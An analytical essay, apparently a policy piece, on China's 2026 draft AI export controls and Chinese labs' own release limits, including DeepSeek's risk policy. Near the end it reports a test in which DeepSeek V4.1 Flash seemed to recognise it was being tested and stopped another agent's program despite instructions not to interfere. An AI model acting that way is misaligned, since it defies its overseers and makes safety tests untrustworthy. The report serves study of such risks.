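Officials had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That addition gave Beijing a say in a commercial sale and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

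The October proposal, Announcement 48 of 2026, covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require export licences for the other 26. In AI, they would ban six and require licences for 17.

The bans and licences are only proposals, but the ministries also introduced a registration duty that took effect the same day and applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters of any listed technology must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license its use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of it. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), exporters mainly have to identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its use and its expected price, none of which concerns safety tests.

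ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which officials had paired a draft with interim registration. It attributes the pairing to Beijing wanting better data on exports before deciding what to license. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a guide for AI companies by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), stresses that registering is not the same as getting permission. But officials who learn about an export in advance can still contact the exporter.

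### Three tests for large models

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- **Compute:** training the model took at least 10^26 operations.
- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Ranking:** the model is among the world's top ten.

"Core technology" includes a model's weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model better or running it faster. A lab could therefore need a licence to send a training method abroad even if it kept the finished model at home.

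The compute figure also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's SB 53, where it served as a rough sign that a model might be dangerous. But American officials used the same number in a January 2025 export rule, which they rescinded that May. MOFCOM says it looked at international practice, so it may have borrowed the number. The figure is weak evidence of motive, because a model that needs that much computing power is likely to be both valuable and capable of harm.

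The ranking test is much vaguer. It relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testers and by large industrial platforms, but doesn't specify which ones. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, training efficiency and safety performance. Rankings often disagree, and ChinaTalk warns that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough to meet the test.

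So a model could need an export licence because it is unusually safe. That requirement would make no sense if the rule were meant only to stop dangerous models from spreading, but it is reasonable if the aim is to protect whatever China does best.

### Is "important data" a further condition?

Press accounts differ on how these tests relate to a separate entry in the draft on training data. The Straits Times describes a restriction on models that were trained on "important data" and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News mentions size and ranking but no condition about data. The difference matters because a lab that trained mostly on public web pages might have used very little important data, which China's cyberspace regulator defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability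 or public safety.

The draft's control points support the wider reading. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe training on important data as one ground for requiring a licence and the three technical tests as another. The draft exempts a model from the entry on important data if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and did not substantially improve research capability in the field it came from, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. It also exempts important data that the public can lawfully obtain. The firm points out that exemption from this entry does not automatically release a model from the technical tests.

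If important data were a further condition of those tests, a model that qualified for the exemption would not be subject to them either. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, also lists the technical thresholds separately, as does Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. A 3-trillion-parameter model trained without any important data would therefore still need a licence.

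The draft treats "core data", a more sensitive category, more severely. Companies could not export a model trained on it at all.

### How Kimi K3 would fare

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. In July, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of the ministry that issued the draft with MOFCOM, had praised the model's size. Its article, which People's Daily Online republished, called K3 the largest open-source model in the world and a new step for Chinese AI.

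K3 almost certainly doesn't meet the compute test. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Most big Chinese models need little compute for their size because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network is used for each token.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B shows how large the effect is. Its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is

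training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (a guess), training took about 1.7×10^25 operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters had been active, it would have taken about 4.3×10^26, well over the threshold. So for now the size test mostly serves the purpose that a compute test serves in American rules.

K3 would probably meet the ranking test too, since it led Arena's front-end coding tests in July, though a model only has to meet one test. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and Moonshot published K3's weights before the draft appeared, so nobody would need a licence to pass on a copy. Moonshot would still need a licence to sell K3's unpublished training code to a foreign company.

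By late October, only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than 2 trillion parameters, and none came from Z.ai. The size test would therefore have covered Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 but not Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. The ranking test might have covered GLM-5.3, but only because an evaluator rated it highly, not because it could attack computer networks.

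Labs can also avoid the size test by keeping their models just under 2 trillion parameters. But the largest models will probably exceed that limit before long. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### Four ways of selling one model abroad

MOFCOM's basic question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal work through the answers for a single restricted model:

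| How foreigners get the model | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| They use it through an API, app or website run from China | No |
| They receive the weights and run the model themselves | Yes, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property |
| The Chinese company runs it in its own cloud abroad | Yes, but automatic licensing can apply |
| They use a lightweight version on a phone or other device | No, though MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight" precisely |

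The exclusion for API access is consistent with almost any motive for the controls. The weights stay in China, so a rival can't copy them directly, and the developer can still supervise its users. But the exclusion does nothing to make developers supervise them. If Vapor Panda paid for access to a hosted DeepSeek model in its October attacks, the draft would not have required anyone to check what the group was doing.

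### The first release of new weights

The exclusion for public technology doesn't by itself cover a new model. Suppose Moonshot finishes a 4-trillion-parameter successor to K3 and wants to put the weights on Hugging Face. The weights aren't public until Moonshot uploads them, and the upload sends them abroad, so Moonshot would need a licence for the first release. The exclusion would cover every later copy.

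MOFCOM proposes to deal with this through automatic licensing, which would let companies export essentially as soon as they file. It would cover open-source releases and some other cases, such as joint research that uses foreign resources. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says these exports could "proceed upon registration". Moonshot would tell the ministry about the model, receive the licence and upload the weights, perhaps on the same day. Under the procedure as described, nobody would test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen.

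Much depends on details that MOFCOM hasn't published. Akin says only that such measures "may be available", and the final rules could attach conditions or let officials select filings for closer review. A ministry that already issues automatic licences can also start refusing them more easily than a ministry with no licensing procedure.

The interim registration gives some idea of how officials might use the system. Its published triggers don't mention open source, but one of them is granting foreigners the right to use Chinese technology, which an open licence does. ChinaTalk also notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

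By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to the Yuyuan Tantian article, which IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* also reports. That was six days after the announcement, which left very little time for a serious assessment of dangerous capabilities. The article doesn't name the models. By Epoch AI's figures, neither company had a model above 2 trillion parameters, so they registered because of the ranking test or another entry, or out of caution. The article comes from the state broadcaster, which had an obvious reason to report that everything had gone smoothly.

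Registration will make future releases better evidence of the Chinese government's views on catastrophic risk than R1's release was. If a company registers a powerful new model and MOFCOM allows its release, at least one official will have seen the registration, though that official may not know anything about cyberattacks or virology.

### Provisions against misuse and provisions that protect technology

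ChinaTalk divides the draft's controls into those that protect intellectual property, those that protect the state, and some in between. It puts the tests for large models in the first group. The table adapts that division to catastrophic risk.

| AI technology | Proposed rule | Purpose it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Generating malicious code that changes itself to avoid detection and can attack critical systems | Ban | Preventing misuse, or keeping a cyber weapon at home |
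| Finding software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence | Preventing misuse, or keeping a cyber weapon at home |
| AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government systems | Ban | Protecting the state |
| Models trained on core or important data | Ban or licence | Protecting data |
| Core technology of very large or top-ranked models | Licence | Protecting valuable technology |
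| Designs for some AI and memory chips, and software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence | Protecting valuable technology |
| Voice recognition and translation of minority languages | Licence | Protecting the state |

The ban on malicious-code technology is the clearest provision against catastrophic misuse. It specifies the harm as an attack on critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and an exporter couldn't avoid it by getting an ordinary licence. Akin describes automatic licensing as available only for restricted technologies, so a company couldn't use that to publish a banned tool either.

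The ban is probably narrow, however. The draft sets technical thresholds for this entry, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal think that officials' classification of a system could depend partly on whether it is mainly aimed at a sensitive use. A general-purpose model that writes good exploits might not be covered. The exclusion for public technology also applies to banned AI technologies. ARTEX, the hacking program used in the October attacks, was already open source, so the ban would probably not apply to it.

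The gap on biological risk is more surprising. Akin's list of the AI entries includes nothing about models that could help someone design or grow a pathogen. A large model with that ability would need a licence because of its size, and an open release of it would qualify for an automatic licence. Yet the biomedical part of the draft would ban the export of gain-of-function modification and directed serial passage, two techniques that can make a pathogen more dangerous. MOFCOM justifies this ban on grounds of human health and national biosecurity, so the ministries were clearly able to write an entry around a catastrophic danger.

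### What MOFCOM means by control

MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It says that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use the malicious-code technology to threaten China's security and the common security of humanity. It says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI always under human control. It also proposes talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

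This wording is stronger than a trade ministry needed to protect its companies. But the ministry's example is about misuse by criminals and hostile groups who get hold of a tool. None of the three tests for large models measures whether a system deceives its testers or resists shutdown, and the agent entries are based on high success rates at planning, using tools and operating other systems. Those abilities could matter for loss of control, but buyers would also want them.

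Elsewhere in the answers, *shikong* (loss of control) has a different meaning. MOFCOM explains the whole revision, including the solar entries, as a way to prevent technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly. Solar cells raise no concern about escaping human supervision, so the ministry must mean here that China could lose control of who has its technology. Some of its language about AI may carry the same meaning.

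### The dispute over motive

Most outside analysts emphasise competition. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance", contrary to MOFCOM's description, and that it targets industries where China has a growing advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary sympathetic to Beijing, proudly describes the listed technologies as national assets and says that China now has its own leverage against American chip controls.

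Chinese specialists described the controls both as protecting Chinese technology and as preventing harm. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says that updating the list stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, describes the AI entries as a new way to prevent proliferation and harm to international peace. ChinaTalk quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so an official who agrees with him could have both motives.

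The three readings of Beijing's tolerance still predict different rules:

- If Beijing were indifferent to catastrophic risk, it would have no reason of its own to name attacks by non-state groups, though it might do so to please foreigners.
- If it mainly wanted influence and industrial strength, it would keep valuable methods at home while letting useful models spread.
- If it had measured the risk, it would tie its limits to the harm a model could do.

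The draft fits the strategic reading best. The size and ranking tests pick out impressive models, and automatic licensing lets companies keep winning foreign users with them. MOFCOM also promises extra help for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Friendly governments may well be trustworthy recipients, but open weights spread beyond the governments that receive them.

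The misuse provisions support the measured-risk reading, but there is serious doubt because a state that uses hackers would want to keep its best malicious-code tools from rivals even if it had no fear of criminals. The mention of non-state actors makes this explanation somewhat less likely, since private groups are unlikely buyers of state secrets, but the drafters could easily have added that wording whatever their motive.

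An export rule also does not restrict releases inside China. A company could give a dangerous model to every customer in the country without applying for permission. Officials reportedly feared most that someone would use the technology against China. That person may well live in China, as the attacker who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions probably does.

The draft's lack of domestic rules counts against a pure safety motive, but less than it seems to, because MOFCOM deals with trade and another body would have to write those rules. Foreigners can usually reach a public download page in China, so an ordinary export licence requirement would in practice restrain most open releases. MOFCOM could have imposed that restraint but offered to grant the licences automatically, which is better evidence of its priorities than the lack of domestic rules.

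The draft also gives labs a reason to release large models quickly because, as ChinaTalk points out, a model published before the final rule takes effect needs no licence. A ministry that thought the next few releases might be catastrophic would hardly have announced the rule in advance and let companies release models in the meantime.

The draft should not change anyone's estimate of Beijing's concern very much, as a rough calculation with guessed probabilities shows. Suppose a government worried about catastrophe would include the malicious-code ban with probability 0.8, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.5. Starting from even odds, the ban raises the probability that Beijing is worried to about 0.62. Suppose also that a worried government would make open-source licences automatic with probability 0.3, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.6. With both provisions included, the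 probability that Beijing is worried is about 0.44. Someone who thinks current open models are fairly harmless would raise the 0.3, since even a worried government could let those models through for now. Raising it to 0.5 changes the final probability to about 0.57.

### Since the comment period closed

The comment period ended on 15 November 2026. There is no public sign that the ministries have issued a final catalogue, so the licences and bans remain proposals while registration continues.

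The final wording on automatic licensing will show more about MOFCOM's motives than any change to the thresholds. If MOFCOM makes the licence depend on tests for cyber and biological capabilities, the trade rule will also serve as a check on catastrophic misuse. If it withdraws automatic licensing from the top-ranked models without requiring any tests, it more likely wants to keep China's best technology in the country.

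## Safety limits that Chinese developers have placed on their own releases

During 2026, as officials worked on the export rule, several Chinese companies began to withhold their strongest models or weaken them before release, though no published Chinese rule required them to. If officials privately asked for these limits, that is evidence that Beijing is worried. But the companies might also have set them to earn more money, to satisfy foreign regulators, or because their own staff were worried.

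### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba withheld the weights of its strongest Qwen 3.6 model in spring 2026, released those of the largest Qwen 3.8 model, and then withheld those of the Qwen 4 flagship, Ding and Anderson reported in November. Smaller models have stayed open. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) links to a report that Alibaba had just released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. The name implies that this model has 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the open Qwen 3.8 flagship.

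Revenue is the best explanation for this pattern, since Alibaba can sell access to a closed model on its own cloud. Alibaba opened a newer flagship a few months after Qwen 3.6, which would have been odd if it had closed Qwen 3.6 because the model was dangerous.

Official pressure is a less convincing explanation for the closures. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen 3.6 came months before Reuters reported on the Ministry of Commerce's meetings with AI companies, and under the October draft Alibaba could expect an automatic licence to publish Qwen 4. Officials may have asked for the closures in private, but if so, they apparently changed their minds over Qwen 3.8.

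Safety may have played a part in the latest decision. Ding and Anderson include Alibaba among the companies whose recent models are weaker at cyberattack, and a company that cared only about selling access would have had little reason to weaken its model. Still, Alibaba could have had separate reasons for closing the weights and reducing the model's hacking ability.

### Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3

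Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This resembles coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw privately tells whoever can fix it and waits before telling anyone else. If Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find the flaws, as seems likely, it gave some defenders a head start on attackers who would later use the same model. The warnings could not help with software that Z.ai never examined.

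The review did not remove the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which came close to that of Claude Mythos Preview.

Concern about safety explains the warnings better than revenue does, because warning strangers about their security takes time and brings in no money, only some good publicity. Officials may also have pressed Z.ai to act, since it had attended the ministry's meetings and officials had reportedly told labs that they feared cyberwar. If officials did ask for the review, they accepted warnings and did not insist that Z.ai remove the ability or keep the weights private.

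### Weaker hacking skills in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they describe recent Chinese models as worse at attack and better at defence.

A developer can limit a model's use for hacking in two main ways. It can train the finished model to refuse hacking requests, though people who download the model can undo this. Or it can leave hacking material out of the training data, so that the model never learns some of the techniques. An attacker would then have to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and money than undoing the refusals. Li Xiaojian, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though not a perfect one.

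It is also hard to remove only the harmful part, because a model needs to understand software flaws to repair them, and an attacker can use the same understanding to break in. In the October attacks in 14 countries, the agents mostly used familiar techniques and stolen keys, so a model that had lost only its advanced exploits could still have done much of the work. Ding and Anderson give no before-and-after test results for either model, so it is hard to say how much safer the changes made them.

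The timing suggests that officials had some influence. A company that weakened its model enough could avoid both the October draft's ban on malicious-code technology and its licence requirement for AI that finds vulnerabilities. Tencent released Hy4 only a few weeks after the draft appeared, which is enough time to add refusals but probably not to filter the training data and retrain a large model. If Tencent did filter the data, it probably decided to do so before the draft appeared, perhaps because officials had consulted leading companies about it.

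Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a safety reason at an event in Hong Kong, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Yao used to work at OpenAI, so his views may reflect the thinking of the international AI industry more than that of any ministry. He also spoke publicly after the government had made its wishes fairly clear, and may have had more than one reason for saying this.

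### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing "systemic risk", which 程 describes as a 12-page document. This was the first time DeepSeek had publicly set conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. For each risk, the company first tests what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The second test matters because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

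DeepSeek treats publishing a model's weights and offering the model through its website or API as separate decisions. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek may therefore approve a model for its own service and still keep the weights private. To decide whether to publish the weights, DeepSeek compares the model in each area of risk with open-weight models and with frontier models that their developers offer only through channels they control.

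| Level | The model's ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier group | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier group | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety |

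In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek staff estimate how much risk would remain after all safeguards and compare it with the red line, the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. They have to record how likely and severe the harm would be, how uncertain they are, and how much risk the release would add. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

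The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. 刘 reports that the members come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts.

Every model that DeepSeek plans to release with open weights must also be tested without the filters that protect its online service. This is sensible, but a determined attacker would go further and retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. A thorough test would include this retraining.

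### A model with two different grades

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and tests it for cyberattack and biology, with these invented scores:

| Area | Strongest open model | Frontier group | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40 | 70 | 50 | L2 |
| Biology | 60 | 80 | 55 | L1 |

The model scores higher in biology than in cyber, but its biology level is lower because other open models already do better in biology. If the new model passes the biology assessment, biology does not prevent the release of its weights.

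The risk of cyberattack requires more work. DeepSeek would test what the model can do without filters, estimate how much it could help an attacker, and apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release, such as removing some hacking material. It would also have to consider a staged release, perhaps by letting security teams use the model for a month before anyone could download it. The committee would vote after these steps.

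The cyber result governs the release of the whole model, because DeepSeek can't publish the model's biology knowledge and withhold its hacking ability. If the committee refused the release, DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API, provided it passed a separate assessment. DeepSeek could also weaken the model's hacking ability until its cyber score fell below 40, which would put it at L1 in both areas.

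The policy grades each area separately, which is one of its better features because an overall ranking can hide large differences between areas. In CAISI's April tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the best American models on difficult science questions but far behind them at hacking.

### How a dangerous model can become L1

A model's level depends on how it compares with its competitors, so the level can change even if the model's capabilities don't. If Moonshot published a model with a cyber score of 55 while the committee was still considering DeepSeek's model, which scored 50, DeepSeek's model would drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval.

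The effect could be large over several years. If the best open model eventually scores 85 for cyberattack and the frontier reaches 95, a DeepSeek model that scores 75 would be L1, although it would have been L3 on the original figures. DeepSeek could follow its policy and still publish models that it would once have considered among the most dangerous in the world.

One defense of this method is that a model's marginal risk is small, since a model that scores 75 adds little danger once anyone can download one that scores 85. But many small additions can add up to a large one. The committee could detect this from the record DeepSeek requires of a model's cumulative contribution to a risk, if it gave that figure weight for L1 models too.

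The choice of tests matters almost as much. Concordia AI rated the August version of V4 Pro below the leading open and closed models in every area it tested, which would make the model L1 in all of them. But V4 Pro slightly outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on the CyberGym benchmark. If DeepSeek had relied on that benchmark and used Fable 5 as its frontier reference, V4 Pro would have been L3 for cyberattack.

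Kimi K3 would probably have been classed as L2. In the British and American tests, it was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, another open model, but well behind the best American models. A policy like DeepSeek's would have required Moonshot to do a red-line analysis and consider a staged release. Moonshot did open K3 to paying users eleven days before publishing the weights, but there is no evidence that it used the time for safety tests.

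### Who checks the margin?

The red lines could keep the levels from drifting, because a red line can stay fixed when competitors improve. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek May Stop Open-Sourcing Its Most Powerful AI Models Over Safety Fears* that DeepSeek calls its red lines prudential commitments, which it will revise as expert opinion changes. According to Actualno, DeepSeek admits that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement. That admission is honest, since nobody has a reliable scale for how much a model helps a bioterrorist, but relying on judgement also leaves DeepSeek free to move a line that becomes inconvenient.

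An L3 release requires an "internally documented margin of safety", in the English version Faisal quotes. DeepSeek's own staff therefore decide whether the gap between the remaining risk and the red line is wide enough, and they keep the record. 程 asks how anyone will quantify that gap. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

DeepSeek has partly answered this objection by promising to publish a model card with every general-purpose release. According to 程, the company will use the card to confirm that it assessed the model, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give its reasons for the release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, its releases will do much better than most of the models in SemiAnalysis's count. However, outsiders will still have only the company's summary, and a card published with the weights comes too late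 to help anyone stop the release.

The tendency tests are another weak point. The Straits Times reports that when Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October, the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though the testers had told it not to interfere. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in ordinary use, and anyone with the weights can retrain its tendencies.

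Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that training alone can't make AI agents safe and that someone also has to monitor them while they work. DeepSeek can monitor agents that run on its own servers, but for published weights it relies on licence terms, reports from the public and the judgement of people who download the model.

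DeepSeek remains committed to open weights. In an earlier document on its training methods, it described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", and in the new policy it writes that the question is "rarely whether to release", but how. Exame notes that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model, though some headlines called the policy a reversal. The policy will be untested until DeepSeek grades a model L3 and has to decide on its release.

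### Europe's influence on the policy

DeepSeek's four risks overlap with the four in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of large models can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code lists cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and two risks that DeepSeek leaves out: loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

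There are other similarities. The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk". The Code calls for developers to define tiers of risk and allow a margin of safety. Its model documentation form covers much of what DeepSeek will put in its model cards, such as the architecture, size, distribution channels and licence. The Code also encourages outside evaluation, which DeepSeek bought from Concordia AI.

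European law gives DeepSeek a practical reason to copy this. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about twice that amount. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy.

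This makes European influence the best explanation for the policy's vocabulary and format, but it is less certain that DeepSeek wrote the policy to comply. No Chinese company was among the Code's first signatories, and DeepSeek might have wanted a respectable safety policy for another purpose and borrowed from the most detailed template available. Chinese researchers were already testing models for manipulation, weapons and cyberattack risks, so the similar lists partly reflect ideas that specialists in many countries share.

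### Pressure from Beijing

In early November the NDRC, China's planning ministry, announced it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. According to Ding and Anderson, an NDRC official said there was now a broad consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, and that China intended to build security measures into the development process.

DeepSeek published its policy about a month after the NDRC's statement. That was enough time to finish a document and choose when to release it, but DeepSeek had almost certainly begun the underlying work earlier, because Concordia AI had to design and run tests before publishing its long assessment of V4 Pro on 25 November. The statement may therefore have influenced when the policy came out, but it probably wasn't the reason DeepSeek began.

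DeepSeek's committee is better evidence of official influence. China's trial rules on science and technology ethics, which ten central bodies issued in 2023, require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek's committee has a similar name and the same minimum size. But the rules cover research ethics generally, so a company could set up such a committee to comply without officials ever having asked it about open weights.

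Actualno attributes the policy directly to a sharp change in China's attitude over the past year. It says this change happened mainly because models had begun to carry out complex tasks by themselves and because TC260 had published its September framework. But it offers no evidence that the framework influenced DeepSeek, which grades a model against its competitors rather than by the method TC260 proposed.

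Chinese developers have limited their open releases for safety in different ways. Alibaba kept a flagship model closed, Z.ai warned organisations about flaws, Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models, and DeepSeek wrote a policy. This variety suggests that they were not following a single order from a ministry, which would probably have led them to act in similar ways. Officials could still have given a general warning and left the details to the companies.

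### DeepSeek's own judgement

In September 2025, well before the draft export controls or the NDRC's statement, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for serious dangers, though it relied on one anonymous source. In January 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) had described Chinese companies' safety promises as increasingly similar to Western ones.

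DeepSeek changed its approach in December 2026 by making its procedure public and attaching consequences to the results. Its earlier silence may also have been partly due to Beijing. Experts told DIGITIMES in 2025 that the authorities' vigilance about AI led Chinese companies to keep risk findings private to avoid damaging market confidence. If they were right, DeepSeek's decision to publish suggests that it now expected officials to tolerate or even welcome such openness.

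By late 2026 DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to look careful. Hackers had used its models against foreign ministries and South Korean financial institutions, and customers might avoid a developer they associated with such attacks. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. One article names 31 investors in a reported DeepSeek funding round, so DeepSeek may have the same motive.

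Inc. Russia points out that DeepSeek's business might benefit from keeping its strongest models closed, since corporate customers would have to rely on its cloud service. But customers who need to keep data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. DeepSeek would then lose some of the users who made it famous, so profit is a doubtful reason for the policy.

DeepSeek probably tested its models out of its own concern, and European law explains much of how it wrote the policy. Chinese officials may have encouraged it to publish. These influences are hard to separate, in part because the state now owns some of the company.

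### From companies to officials

A company's caution is only weak evidence of what officials believe, because European law and the company's own fears would push it toward a policy like DeepSeek's whether or not officials were worried about catastrophe. Suppose the probability that it would adopt such a policy is 0.6 if officials are worried and 0.45 if they aren't. If we start with a probability of 0.5 that officials are worried, learning of the policy raises it to about 0.57.

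A written ministry order to withhold a particular model because it could help make a pathogen would be much stronger evidence of concern, but no such order has become public. If worried officials would issue one with probability 0.2 and unconcerned officials with probability 0.02, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.91 that officials are worried. (All four numbers are guesses.)

Official tolerance may also reflect companies' own caution. If officials know that DeepSeek will test a model and hold it back when necessary, they have less reason to block releases themselves, even if they are worried. This could explain a hands-off approach from late 2026 onward, but not the earlier one, because DeepSeek had no published policy when it released R1, and Moonshot released K3 before most of these changes.

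It may also become harder to tell how much danger Beijing would accept. The clearest test would come if a company wanted to publish a model with proven, serious abilities in cyberattack or biology and officials had to decide whether to allow it. If DeepSeek's committee stops such a model first, officials will never have to make that decision in public, though a rival without a similar policy could still force them to.
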